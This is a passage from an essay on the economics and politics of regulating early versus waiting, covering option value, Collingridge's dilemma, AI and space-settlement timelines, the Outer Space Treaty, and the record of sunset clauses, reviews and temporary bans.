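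*Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (De Lara, 2018) builds on earlier work that gives a fairly intuitive test. The prospect of learning favours restraint if the information will be more useful to people who held back than to people who went ahead. In the worked example, a government that has allowed the activity and then learns nothing should try to stop it, and can expect −20q in the second period if entrenchment is equally likely for good and bad activities. If it learns the truth, it can expect 25 − 45q, so the information is worth 25(1 − q). A government that has banned the activity can expect 0 without the information and 25(1 − s) with it. If people learn equally well either way, the prospect of learning therefore adds more to the value of the ban when the ban is easier to undo than the activity.

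The test is harder to apply when people choose how much to consume and the harm grows with the total consumed over time. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, compare two societies that consume the same possibly toxic good and face the same risk, but only one expects scientists to learn more about the risk before the second period. They examine whether that society should consume less now.

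Expecting to learn has two opposing effects on how much the society consumes now. It can put off sacrifices until it knows whether it needs them, so it can consume more now. But it will then consume a lot if the news is good and cut back sharply if the news is bad, which makes its future more variable as seen from today. Some people respond to a more variable future by saving more, a tendency economists call prudence, and here they would save by consuming less of the good now.

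Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of learning calls for more caution now only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. If v is the value people get from consumption, the condition is

−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′)

In a standard family of functions, a number γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If c is consumption, risk aversion is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition reduces to γ < 1. An extra pound must then be worth more than half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If it is worth less than that, the prospect of learning is a reason to consume more now.

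The authors call their conditions "quite restrictive but plausible" and find that the comparison comes out basically the same with or without an irreversibility constraint on what people can do later. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that the advice to preserve more flexibility when there is more uncertainty has a "weak economic basis", because people may also want to pass on more wealth to a more uncertain future. *Precautionary principle*, also by Gollier and Treich, adds that governments can misuse the principle for protectionism or demagogy.

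These results weaken the popular arguments that an early rule is justified simply because the harm is uncertain and permanent, or unjustified simply because people will know more later.

### What recent models add

In most of these calculations, the planner learns the truth all at once. Newer models let her learn gradually, using Bayes' rule to update her probabilities as evidence comes in. Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, adapted Pindyck's model to a planner who doesn't know whether the harm from pollution is rising or falling on average. She watches it fluctuate and should cut emissions once she is confident enough that it is rising.

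The confidence she needs to cut emissions rises over time, so evidence that would justify a cut early on may not justify one later. If the harm starts out high, she should cut emissions immediately unless she is almost certain it will fall. If it starts out low, she will probably never cut them.

The model also shows that different kinds of uncertainty have different effects on when to act, so saying only that the future is very uncertain doesn't justify acting early or late. Larger random fluctuations in the harm delay action on average, in line with the usual argument for waiting. But a wider gap between the two possible trends brings action forward, and also lets the planner find out sooner which trend she faces.

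*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) applies a similar calculation to the climate. Waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping points together favour early action.

Basei and colleagues assume a single permanent cut in emissions because governments rarely revise major environmental policies, so their planner can't try a provisional rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who can keep adjusting the rules. In their model, a company, such as an AI firm, decides how fast to expand a technology that nobody can scale back. People learn about its dangers partly by expanding it and partly as time passes. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may ignore some of the harm to others or gain unusually large profits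 if the technology succeeds.

Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale of the technology at each date and changes as the regulator learns. The regulator sets the cap at the level she would choose if she ran the technology herself. A company with private reasons for caution can stay below the cap. They prove that allowing this never leaves the public worse off on average than the regulator's own plan would. No other policy has a better worst case across everything the company might know or want. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive limit is also the only policy with this best worst case that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

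The speed limit resembles the small trial in the worked example, except that the trial keeps growing as long as the news is good. It also gives people time to make the technology safer, which Koh and Sanguanmoo add in an extension of the model. But the regulator has to be able to enforce the limit and has to want what is good for the public. She also has to be able to describe her uncertainty, which in the model is simply about whether the technology is good or bad.

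### If the answer doesn't come

Waiting has no value as a source of information if nobody learns from it. The OECD's definition of quasi-option value includes an opportunity to learn, but that opportunity isn't guaranteed. Pindyck wrote in 1998 that there was little sign that uncertainty about the social costs of global warming, acid rain and species extinction was being resolved, and in his model it is never resolved.

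Estimates of climate sensitivity, the amount the planet eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles, show how slow learning can be. Cai points out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees in 2013, the same range that a report by Jule Charney had given in 1979. The panel had raised the lower end to 2 degrees in 2007, then lowered it again in 2013. It narrowed the range to between 2.5 and 4 degrees in 2021, 42 years after Charney's report.

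In the worked example, one period of the activity always reveals the truth. Suppose instead that it does so with chance W, and that a government that has learned nothing tries to stop the activity. If entrenchment is again equally likely for good and bad activities, waiting is worth 25W(1 − q) − 20q. With q at 0.3, it is worth 11.5 if W is 1 but only 2.75 if W is 0.5. If W is below about 0.34, waiting is worse than a permanent ban.

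So a low L counts against a ban only if the ban itself stops people from learning. If people have a 50% chance of learning the truth whether or not the activity goes ahead, the provisional ban is worth 10 units and waiting is worth 2.75. A critic who opposes a ban because it would prevent useful experience needs some evidence that the experience would be informative.

The example also treats an activity as either stoppable or not. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* describes reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on both how much an action's effects would fade on their own and how much people could reverse them if they tried. A planner could replace q with a range of partial failures, but she would need to know much more about the activity to do this well.

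### What the list leaves out

Every figure here is calculated from only two possible outcomes. Suppose the activity also had a 2% chance of causing a disaster worth −1,000 in its first period. That would lower the value of waiting by 20 units, from 11.5 to −8.5. If nobody had thought of the disaster, a planner would still calculate 11.5.

Unlisted options are a little easier to deal with than unlisted disasters. Suppose somebody invents a safe version of a bad activity by the second period. A government that waited or adopted a provisional ban may be able to use it, but one bound by a permanent ban on every version can't. A new option never makes a well-informed and well-meaning decision-maker worse off, because she can ignore it. The calculation therefore tends to underrate flexible choices when people are likely to invent alternatives, although nobody can say by how much.

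### Who will hold the option

The calculation so far assumes that the person deciding later will stop a bad activity if she can and will repeal a ban only if the activity is good. A similar assumption appears in the debate about human extinction. Some people who are unsure whether humanity's future will be good still want to prevent extinction, because survivors could decide to end civilisation later. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* replies that people in the worst futures would be the least able or willing to make that decision.

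Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, whom the essay quotes, expect most future harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people today would. Lukas Gloor similarly argues that if careful altruists end up in control, most of the bad futures will already have been avoided. He still gives option value some weight because later people will know more, but thinks its supporters often exaggerate it.

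A dangerous activity can create the same problem if it weakens the people who are supposed to control it. For example, an industry might do great harm because it had grown powerful enough to ignore the law, and the government would then struggle to use any option it had kept open.

The worked example can include a reckless later government, meaning one that lets the activity go ahead whatever the evidence. We keep q at 0.3, s at 0.2 and L at 0.8, and assume for now that nobody can break a permanent ban.

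| Choice | No reckless governments | 20% chance, whether the activity is good or bad | 40% chance if the activity is bad, none if it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then decide | 11.5 | 5.2 | −1.1 |
| Provisional ban | 16 | 9.6 | 1.6 |

The overall chance of a reckless government is 20% in the last two columns. Concentrating all of that risk in the cases where the activity is bad makes waiting worse than a permanent ban and removes most of the provisional ban's value. A planner who considers only how trustworthy later governments will be on average can therefore badly overrate flexibility.

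The result doesn't automatically favour permanent rules, because a reckless government may break those too. If it could break a permanent ban half the time, the ban would be worth −9 units in the last column, less than either waiting or the provisional ban. Permanence helps only insofar as it makes a rule harder to break. Today's government may also be the reckless one, and it could use a permanent rule to stop its successors from ending a harmful activity.

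One reader commented that the essay's title is too broad, since its argument is about extinction and people might take it as a case against keeping options open in general. Another wrote that option value works best when the person who keeps the options open will also use them, and that humanity as a whole might choose the opposite of what he would. A planner therefore has less reason to leave the decision to later people if her values are unusual than if most of them will probably share her values. But later people would also have more reason to object if a planner with unusual values made the decision permanent.

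## Reasons to govern before the problem is understood

Waiting for better information is only useful if people can still act when they get it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that they often can't. While a technology is new, people can control it but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

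### Collingridge's dilemma of control

Collingridge used electricity planning to explain how a technology becomes entrenched. Planners who fear power cuts assume demand will be high and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more electricity because there is plenty, which seems to confirm the forecast. Another large station now looks safer than energy efficiency or smaller local generators. Competition can have a similar effect when firms or countries all try to improve the same design and nobody explores alternatives.

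The dilemma gives a reason to wait as well as a reason to act early, though people often cite it for the second. Suppose a regulator has to choose between two rules, one of which would do 10 units of good and the other 10 units of harm. As time passes, it becomes easier for her to tell which rule is which, but harder to impose either one.

| When she acts | Chance of picking the right rule | Chance she can impose it | Expected benefit |
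|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 90% | 0 |
| In the middle | 75% | 60% | 3 |
| Late | 95% | 10% | 0.9 |

With these invented numbers, she should act in the middle period because her control declines gradually. If she were going to lose control all at once, as people might when self-replicating probes left the solar system, the best time to act could be just before the launch. If she didn't know the launch date, she would have to act sooner, with less knowledge, or risk being too late.

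Collingridge's formula doesn't define when "early" ends and "late" begins. Genus and Stirling report a related complaint from a 2012 paper by Kiran, who thought a simple division between early and late decisions was too crude because it leaves out the middle of the process, when people from several fields can work out what a technology is for while engineers are still developing it. The vagueness is worse for outer space. Today is very early for governing settlements around other stars but fairly late for deciding whether states may claim them, since the Outer Space Treaty dealt with that in 1967.

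*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, accepts that the dilemma describes a real tension but argues that experience has refuted its extreme form, in which adequate control is impossible. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new kind of factory may emit pollutants that regulators already know how to measure and limit. Governments began to control car emissions only after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but the controls eventually became adequate.

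Nuclear power was Collingridge's clearest example of the dilemma, yet the article counts it as a success. The danger comes from a fairly small number of plants, which have expert operators and can be built with several layers of protection. The article puts the eventual cancer deaths from the Chernobyl accident at about 4,000, compared with 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone.

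These examples are reassuring only where people get the chance to catch up. According to the article, late controls count as a success only if nature doesn't collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime. It also lists risks harder to manage, including those with newly identified causes and those that depend heavily on how people and governments respond to a technology. Settling other stars would probably involve both kinds. But probes might leave from a handful of launch sites, which governments could supervise much as they supervise reactors.

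Genus and Stirling complain that many writers cite Collingridge's dilemma without engaging with the rest of his work. He didn't think regulators were helpless, and his best-known remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. He also thought regulators could avoid big mistakes by studying similar past decisions, even when they knew little about the new technology. With this approach, people judge an innovation more by qualities they can observe now, such as openness and flexibility, than by predictions of where it will lead.

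Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, but didn't explain how to identify them in advance or how they could influence more powerful interests. This omission is serious for a star treaty, since nearly everyone it would affect has not been born yet.

### First movers and slow institutions

If governments wait to make rules, whoever acts first may settle the question for them. President Truman's claim to the American continental shelf in 1945 prompted other countries to make their own claims. 80,000 Hours worries that countries racing to land the first people on Mars, or to put the first permanent structures on the Moon, might similarly establish uncooperative norms that last long into the future. If groups settle space separately before they agree on anything, it could be much harder to get them all to ban a powerful weapon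 afterwards. Without a rule, the first country or company to launch self-replicating probes might decide how people live in most of the places anyone ever settles.

Weapons are probably the best case for moving early. 80,000 Hours thinks arms control may be easier before anyone has built or tested the weapon, presumably because nobody has to give one up. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that the norms countries are now setting for autonomous weapons could affect how far they build up drone armies later.

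But an early rule also gives some parties more say than others. The United States and the Soviet Union had the most influence over the Outer Space Treaty, and the countries and companies that launch rockets in 2030 would have the most influence over a treaty written then. So the choice may be between letting the first to write a rule decide and letting the first to launch decide. The rule-writers at least have to persuade some other countries. First movers' precedents are also less binding than they look while rivals can still contest them, as China and Russia have done by announcing their own lunar framework, though nobody could contest the instructions aboard a fleet of probes that had already left.

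Another reason to start early is that institutions take a long time to build. The Law of the Sea Convention came into force 27 years after Arvid Pardo's 1967 speech on the seabed, and its mining regulations are still unfinished. MacAskill and Moorhouse think even superintelligent AI might not speed up such negotiations dramatically. Decision-makers also need years to learn about the problem.

The time needed to negotiate a treaty determines how far ahead to start, but it isn't a reason to start immediately. If a star treaty would take 30 years to negotiate and the first probes will leave in 200, negotiators can wait 170 years, but nobody knows when the probes will leave.

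### Hanson and Ord on when to start

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), the economist argued for waiting. He was discussing the risks of advanced AI, but his reasons are general. People will know more about a problem later, and if they save their resources they will have more to spend on it. He asks us to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy, and says it would have been crazy for them to build up a field of study on nuclear war.

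Hanson allows for exceptions, mainly for problems that arrive suddenly. Suppose probes will be ready in 200 years on average. If progress consists of many small steps, the wait may be 10% longer or shorter, and nobody has to act for a long time. If progress depends on a single breakthrough that could come at any moment, the chance of it is 0.5% every year. Negotiators who began a 30-year treaty process today would then have a 14% chance of finishing too late. Hanson thinks most innovation comes in small steps, so he expects concrete signs of trouble before it is too late to respond.

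Hanson's advice is only as reliable as his estimate of the time available. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives a very different range of expert opinion. Even its example of someone who expects a long wait, Ege Erdil, has a median date of 2045 for AI that can do all remote work. Hanson may still be right, but anyone who planned around his estimate would now have to allow for far less time. The same could happen to someone who assumes that probes are two centuries away.

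Hanson also told AI Impacts that if many people raise the alarm publicly before a problem is acute, the public may learn to dismiss them and take the problem less seriously when it arrives. Ord shares this concern, and fears that people who name a specific year for advanced AI will discredit themselves if the year passes without it.

Twelve years earlier, Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* had argued that the right time to act depends on the kind of work. Like Hanson, Ord thought people are nearsighted about the future. Someone who spends a decade on a distant threat may find that she chose the wrong threat or the wrong approach, or that others would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

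He saw four reasons to do other kinds of work early:

- If people are heading in the wrong direction, a correction helps more the sooner they make it.
- Skills and better organisation pay off for longer if people acquire them early.
- Some work multiplies. An hour spent recruiting people to a cause could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Some tasks have to follow one another, as a builder has to finish one storey before starting the next. This was the reason Ord was least sure of, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

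Hanson and Ord agree that resources can grow if people don't spend them on specific problems too soon. Hanson sees this as a reason to save them, while Ord sees it as a reason to put early effort into making them grow. Ord's rough guess, which he didn't derive from data, is that work on growth or on choosing a better direction could be worth ten times as much now as later.

Ord was writing about people's time and effort, but his distinction between specific work and general resources is also useful for rules. A detailed code for owning star systems is specific work and should probably be written late. An international body competent to handle whatever space questions come up is a general resource, so there is more reason to build it early. Ord's argument may understate the case for postponing the code, because a researcher who picks the wrong problem wastes her own time, while the wrong code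 may bind other people.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord adds that waiting for the uncertainty to go away won't work for advanced AI, because it is unlikely to go away until the AI arrives. He compares an official who picks a convenient arrival date to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Ord's own 80% range for the arrival of AI that transforms the world is 3 to 100 years. He wants governments to prepare for an early arrival and also back projects that need years to mature. He is less keen on plans that depend on today's leaders and companies, since many of them may have lost their influence by the time the plans matter. For a star treaty, this reasoning favours principles that don't depend on which countries currently have the best rockets.

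### Leaving decisions to better advisers

Some people think very capable AI will make most early governance unnecessary. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They consider a sceptic who extends the critics' argument about space law to every other problem and concludes that people need to prepare only for the danger that such an AI won't share human aims.

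They agree with the sceptic about some problems. Anyone who searches for new drugs by hand today will make a difference only until AI can do it faster. They also expect nanotechnology and methods of reshaping people's preferences to arrive late, and see limited value in preparing for them now. It would still help if a few people developed some expertise.

Other problems may arise before the AI that could help with them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then also control the more capable AI that came later. The leaders who could ask AI for advice also have to be chosen in advance. Political terms and chief executives' tenures usually last for years, so it may be too late to replace a reckless leader once progress speeds up. Even under good leaders, procurement and privacy rules could stop officials from consulting the best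 systems, and officials might ignore advice they dislike.

Sometimes people can postpone a decision only by making a rule early. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system, at least temporarily or without widespread approval. This would give people time to work out, with far better advice, how to govern the stars. Negotiators would need to know much less to write this agreement than to write an ownership code, but they would still have to decide who can end the pause and how to stop a country that ignores it.

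Their paper also gives some support to critics of early rules. In it, they imagine all the discoveries and upheavals of the century after 1925 happening in a single decade, and concede that nobody in 1925 could have foreseen many of the biggest challenges, even by trying hard. For example, negotiators could hardly have written useful rules for nuclear weapons before anyone had discovered fission.

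They might still have prepared governments to make decisions quickly. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that with only twenty-four hours to decide, the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course. This is a reason for early work on how governments make decisions, but only a weak reason for a treaty that tries to settle particular questions in advance.

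### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

A treaty on the stars may be easier to negotiate while nobody knows who will reach them. Philosophers call this choosing from behind a veil of ignorance, because the parties don't know which role they will have under the rules they choose. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to the United States and China, which might agree that whoever builds superintelligent AI first will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. A country may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources to a 20% chance of everything. Once one country has built superintelligent AI first, it no longer has any reason to offer such a deal.

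This works only if a country values each extra share of resources less than the last. If the benefit rises with the square root of the country's share, a guaranteed 20% is worth 0.45 and a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2. If the benefit rises in direct proportion, both are worth 0.2 and the country gains nothing by signing. A government that mainly wants its citizens to be comfortable would probably take the guarantee, but one that wants as many settlements as possible might value its thousandth star as much as its first and so have no reason to prefer it.

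Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), also by Moorhouse, argues that some deals benefit both sides only while they share the same uncertainty. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work.) Insurance is the classic example, since a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy only before lightning strikes the house. The argument is a reply to the many people who think we should avoid lasting agreements until we have had time to reflect.

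Moorhouse's summary for Forethought, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, recommends safeguards such as requiring the parties to demonstrate that they understand the deal, limiting the fraction of future resources they can stake, and providing a way to void deals that were clearly misconceived when made. The last safeguard would help with possibilities that nobody had thought of, but it would also give the eventual winner an excuse to walk away. The winner may be the strongest party by then, so such a deal needs a way to hold the winner to its promise.

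The veil-of-ignorance argument also requires the parties to be about equally ignorant of who stands to gain. By 1979 everyone knew which countries had rockets, and the Moon Agreement's sharing rules did not win those countries' support. Parties can learn who stands to gain well before the technology is ready to use.

States tend to care less about the very far future, which may also make agreement easier, though it isn't obvious that this happens in practice. A country with a 0.5% chance each year of ceasing to exist has only an 8% chance of surviving for 500 years. 80,000 Hours suggests that such a country's leaders could signal goodwill by voting for whatever is best for other countries on a question that distant.

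But the goodwill may not last. When settlement is only 50 years away, the same country has a 78% chance of surviving to benefit from it, so its leaders have much more reason to break the promise. The low stakes that make an early agreement easy also give the signatories little reason to set up proper enforcement at the start.

### Duties to future people

People may have a duty to attempt early governance even if it is difficult. Düvel and Schmidt defend such a duty when basic rights are threatened and a feasible, proportionate response exists. The duty also depends on the claims that future people will have basic rights that matter to decisions today and that, in some cases, only sustained governance can protect those rights.

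A well-known objection to the claim that future people's rights matter today is that a policy that changes who is born can hardly make those people worse off, since without it they wouldn't exist. Düvel and Schmidt reply that rights don't depend on identity, so if there will be people in 2300, we have duties to respect their rights, whoever they turn out to be.

They add their own argument, based on the right to have children. That right is worth little, they say, if would-be parents can't expect their children to have basic rights too. One of those rights is the right to have children, so the argument applies again to the grandchildren and to every generation after them. They present it as plausible rather than proven. It relies on a demanding version of the original right, because many people would say a couple can reasonably start a family without any guarantee for their descendants a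 thousand years later.

Proportionality is stricter here than in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Düvel and Schmidt think many people today may have to accept considerable economic losses to protect the basic rights of a smaller number of future people. But they take seriously the objection from generational sovereignty, the right of each generation to govern itself. Long-term rules have to be hard to change to survive a change of government, so they limit what later voters can do.

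Düvel and Schmidt compare this to Ulysses tying himself to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Their political example is the former Soviet republics that used European Union membership to make legal and market reforms harder to reverse. But a star treaty would bind people who never agreed to it, whereas Ulysses tied up only himself. Düvel and Schmidt acknowledge that long-term governance imposes duties on near-future generations that they might not have chosen. They think whether this is justified depends on the case, and that a small loss of sovereignty may be justified if it prevents a serious threat to basic rights.

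A star treaty passes part of this test, because a plain ban on claims would take very little from anyone while nobody could reach the stars. But anyone who relies on this duty also has to show that only governance sustained from now on would protect future people, which is harder. Düvel and Schmidt consider an asteroid that people could deflect at great expense but without much preparation, and conclude that their argument wouldn't apply to it. If states could still agree on a good star treaty in the last decade before launch, their argument wouldn't apply to the stars either.

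### The Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967, two and a half years before anyone walked on the Moon. It bars national claims in space and leaves space free for all countries to explore and use. Article IV forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon, or to build military bases on the Moon. Article VI makes each government responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them, though hardly any companies were active there at the time.

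The treaty was earlier on some of these questions than on others. Both superpowers could already launch large objects into orbit, so the ban on orbiting bombs came only just before the capability, if at all. The ban on lunar claims came a few years before the first landing and decades before any realistic prospect of settlement. The treaty may have come centuries early as a rule about other stars.

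The Outer Space Treaty leaves the line between using resources and owning them undecided. It also created no court or agency to settle disputes, doesn't ban conventional weapons in orbit, and offers little guidance on debris. 80,000 Hours reports that launches have left about 130 million pieces of junk in space, and that no international authority both monitors and enforces traffic rules in orbit.

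Governments have used the gap in the rules on resources more than any other. In its 2015 law on private ownership of space resources, the United States stated that it claims no sovereignty over any celestial body. According to 80,000 Hours, the United Arab Emirates' law covers any company with its headquarters or a subsidiary there. The Artemis Accords, which also allow mining, provide for temporary "safety zones" around a country's operations, where others should coordinate with it to avoid harmful interference.

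Supporters of these laws often compare mining in space to fishing, since a crew owns its catch without owning the sea. The comparison works less well for a small deposit of ice in a lunar crater, because the first company to arrive could use it up while its safety zone kept others at a distance. The treaty stopped first movers from claiming the Moon but left them a good deal of power over its resources.

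The Outer Space Treaty has a good record against territorial claims, and no state has successfully annexed any part of space. After Apollo 11, Congress declared by law that planting an American flag on the Moon was a gesture of national pride and not a claim of sovereignty. In 1976 several equatorial countries claimed the stretches of orbit directly above them, which are valuable for communications satellites, but other states rejected the claims.

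It is harder to say how much of this is due to the treaty. Lunar territory would have been of little use to a country that couldn't occupy it, so states might not have claimed any even without the treaty. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is a better test, because both superpowers could have broken it. Nobody has publicly shown that either did. In 2024, however, the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied.

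There is little sign that the treaty has prevented anything better. Companies might have invested more in the Moon if they could have owned land there, but cost more likely explains their absence. 80,000 Hours estimates that launching a kilogram cost roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle, compared with less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. The treaty was also vague about resources, which left later governments free to add rules, though they mostly did so without waiting for one another.

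The treaty therefore counts as at least a partial success on the problems its drafters had in mind. It required states to give up things that none of them yet had, and it put off deciding how to divide the resources. Many early rules require more, so we can't infer from the treaty that they would do as well.

The treaty is untested for other stars. Article XVI lets any party withdraw on a year's notice, so a country could lawfully leave shortly before launching its probes. Many lawyers think the ban on claims would still apply as customary international law, but other states would have to enforce it before the probes were out of reach.

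## Rules made to be revised, and how they fail

Leaving the Outer Space Treaty frees a country from its rules without improving them. People who want to govern early often propose a more orderly approach, in which a rule's makers agree from the start how and when they will reconsider it. If this worked reliably, most of the dispute about early governance would go away, because a government could act before it understood a problem and fix its mistakes later.

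### What makes a decision easy to correct

Collingridge answered the dilemma of control by preferring decisions that people can easily correct. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his definition, which requires that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, that the mistake does little damage, and that they can undo the damage quickly and cheaply. For example, Genus and Stirling explain that a system of many small production units leaves people more options than one that depends on a few very large units with expensive, specialised infrastructure.

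A ban on claiming other stars meets most of these conditions, but states might not discover a mistake in it for centuries because it would have hardly any observable effects. A rule on lunar mining would produce evidence of how well it works within a few years of the first mine opening, but by then companies would have invested based on the rule.

Croy's main complaint is that keeping a decision correctable is expensive, as Collingridge admitted, and that nobody can estimate the expense when Collingridge wants people to pay it. Collingridge argued that nobody in 1908 could have predicted the car's social effects. Croy points out that nobody then could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution either. A developer can't spend her whole budget on detecting errors, and to decide how much to spend she needs some idea of how common and serious they will be. Collingridge thought she could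 judge a system's flexibility without predicting how it would interact with the world. Croy replies that the mistakes may be trivial, or the problem so urgent that a less flexible approach is better, as with the search for a cure for AIDS.

Croy thinks that people who know almost nothing about a technology have no reason to prefer one path to another, even if one is easier to correct. If they know a little, they should pursue varied options, including some they can easily correct. Engineers can follow this advice more easily than diplomats, because a worldwide treaty is a single option that everyone has to take.

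### Laws that expire

Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", because the earth belongs to the living. Forethought quotes him to support its proposal that major new laws should lapse unless lawmakers reauthorise them. By one estimate, the median lifespan of a national constitution is also 19 years, although few countries replace theirs on a timetable.

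A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, so a deadlock that would leave an ordinary law in place lets this one expire. In terms of the earlier formula for a provisional ban, the clause lowers the chance that an attempt at repeal will fail but adds a chance that a good ban will end by accident.

Suppose a rule has a 60% chance of being good. A good rule is worth 10 units if it continues, and a bad one does 10 units of harm. Lawmakers are deadlocked 30% of the time, and otherwise they keep good rules and end bad ones. Deadlock leaves an ordinary rule in place but lets a rule with a sunset clause expire. The ordinary rule is then worth 4.8 units on average and the one with the clause 4.2, so the clause does slightly more harm than good. But if the people who profit from bad rules block repeal often enough that those rules survive 60% of the time, the ordinary rule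 is worth only 3.6 units and the clause is worth having.

Lawmakers often renew temporary laws out of habit. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the 1974 Birmingham pub bombings. The Act would lapse after six months unless renewed, but Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting versions of it until the permanent Terrorism Act 2000 replaced them. The United States Congress set sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen permanent. It repeatedly extended the other two until 2020, when it failed to agree on a renewal and they lapsed.

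Lawmakers may renew a law because it works, but they may also renew it to avoid blame. A politician who lets a terrorism law lapse can expect to be blamed for the next attack, while hardly anyone will blame her for keeping a power the police didn't need. Sometimes the incentives favor letting a law lapse. When the American ban on many semi-automatic weapons reached its ten-year limit in 2004, its opponents only had to keep Congress from renewing it.

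Forethought's example of a success is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements, began to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Forethought says countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first agreements were temporary. During those years, the members could learn from a working satellite network, an advantage the parties to a star treaty would not have.

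It is hard to choose an expiry date for a law about a problem that might arrive in 50 years or 1,000. Forethought suggests that the law could instead expire once the world's computers have done a certain amount of computation, so that lawmakers would have to reconsider it sooner if AI greatly sped up events.

### Reviews that change nothing

A scheduled review leaves the rule in force but obliges the parties to reconsider it. The Moon Agreement of 1979 required the United Nations General Assembly to take up the question of its review ten years after it took effect. In 1994, the Assembly decided to take no further action. None of the leading spacefaring states had joined, so they had little reason to want a better version.

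The people with the most reason to take part in a review are usually those who already benefit from the rule, and they often hold most of the relevant data. The interests that a review should examine can therefore end up controlling it, a problem political scientists call capture.

A review can also weaken later ones. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required its parties to decide after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Countries without nuclear weapons gave up the threat of letting the treaty lapse, one of their best ways to press the nuclear powers to disarm. In return they received promises and stronger reviews every five years, but the review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document.

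The 1991 environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty deals with disagreement more carefully. It bans mining in Antarctica and allows any of the treaty's voting members to call a review conference from 2048. The ban continues unless the parties agree on a change and bring it into force. This default makes sense if the effects of mining would be harder to undo than those of waiting a few more decades.

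### Temporary bans that stay

In 1974 a group of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with safety precautions. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested the risks were lower than many had feared.

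The ban on commercial whaling was meant to be temporary but is still in force. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to set catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season, and said it would consider other limits by 1990. Its scientists developed a cautious method for calculating catch limits, which the Commission accepted in 1994 but has never used to set commercial quotas. Lifting the ban requires three-quarters of the votes. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

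Many people are glad the whaling ban stayed because they think it is wrong to kill whales at all, so better estimates of whale numbers couldn't persuade them to lift it. At Asilomar, by contrast, the scientists deciding whether to resume the experiments mostly wanted to resume them. Anyone proposing a moratorium could therefore ask in advance who would have to agree to end it and what evidence would persuade them.

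### Commitments that wait for a sign

If nobody knows when a problem will arrive, lawmakers can write a rule that takes effect only when a specified condition is met. Forethought suggests that restrictions on space resources could start once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments would give up very little at first and wouldn't have to guess a date.

The sign needs a careful definition, though. The Space Foundation, an American non-profit, valued the space economy at $613 billion in 2024, or about half of 1% of world output. Most of that money pays for things like satellite services on Earth, which have little to do with who owns an asteroid. The Moon Agreement's sign, that mining is about to become feasible, is vaguer still, and its parties could argue about it for years.

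As the condition that triggers a rule gets closer, the governments or companies that would have to pay realize it will be them, and they start trying to loosen the rule. In 1997 the countries preparing to adopt the euro agreed that a government whose deficit exceeded 3% of national income would normally face a corrective procedure and eventually fines. Germany had pressed hardest for the rule, but in November 2003, when Germany and France were both over the limit, European finance ministers suspended the procedures against them. Governments made the rules more flexible in 2005.

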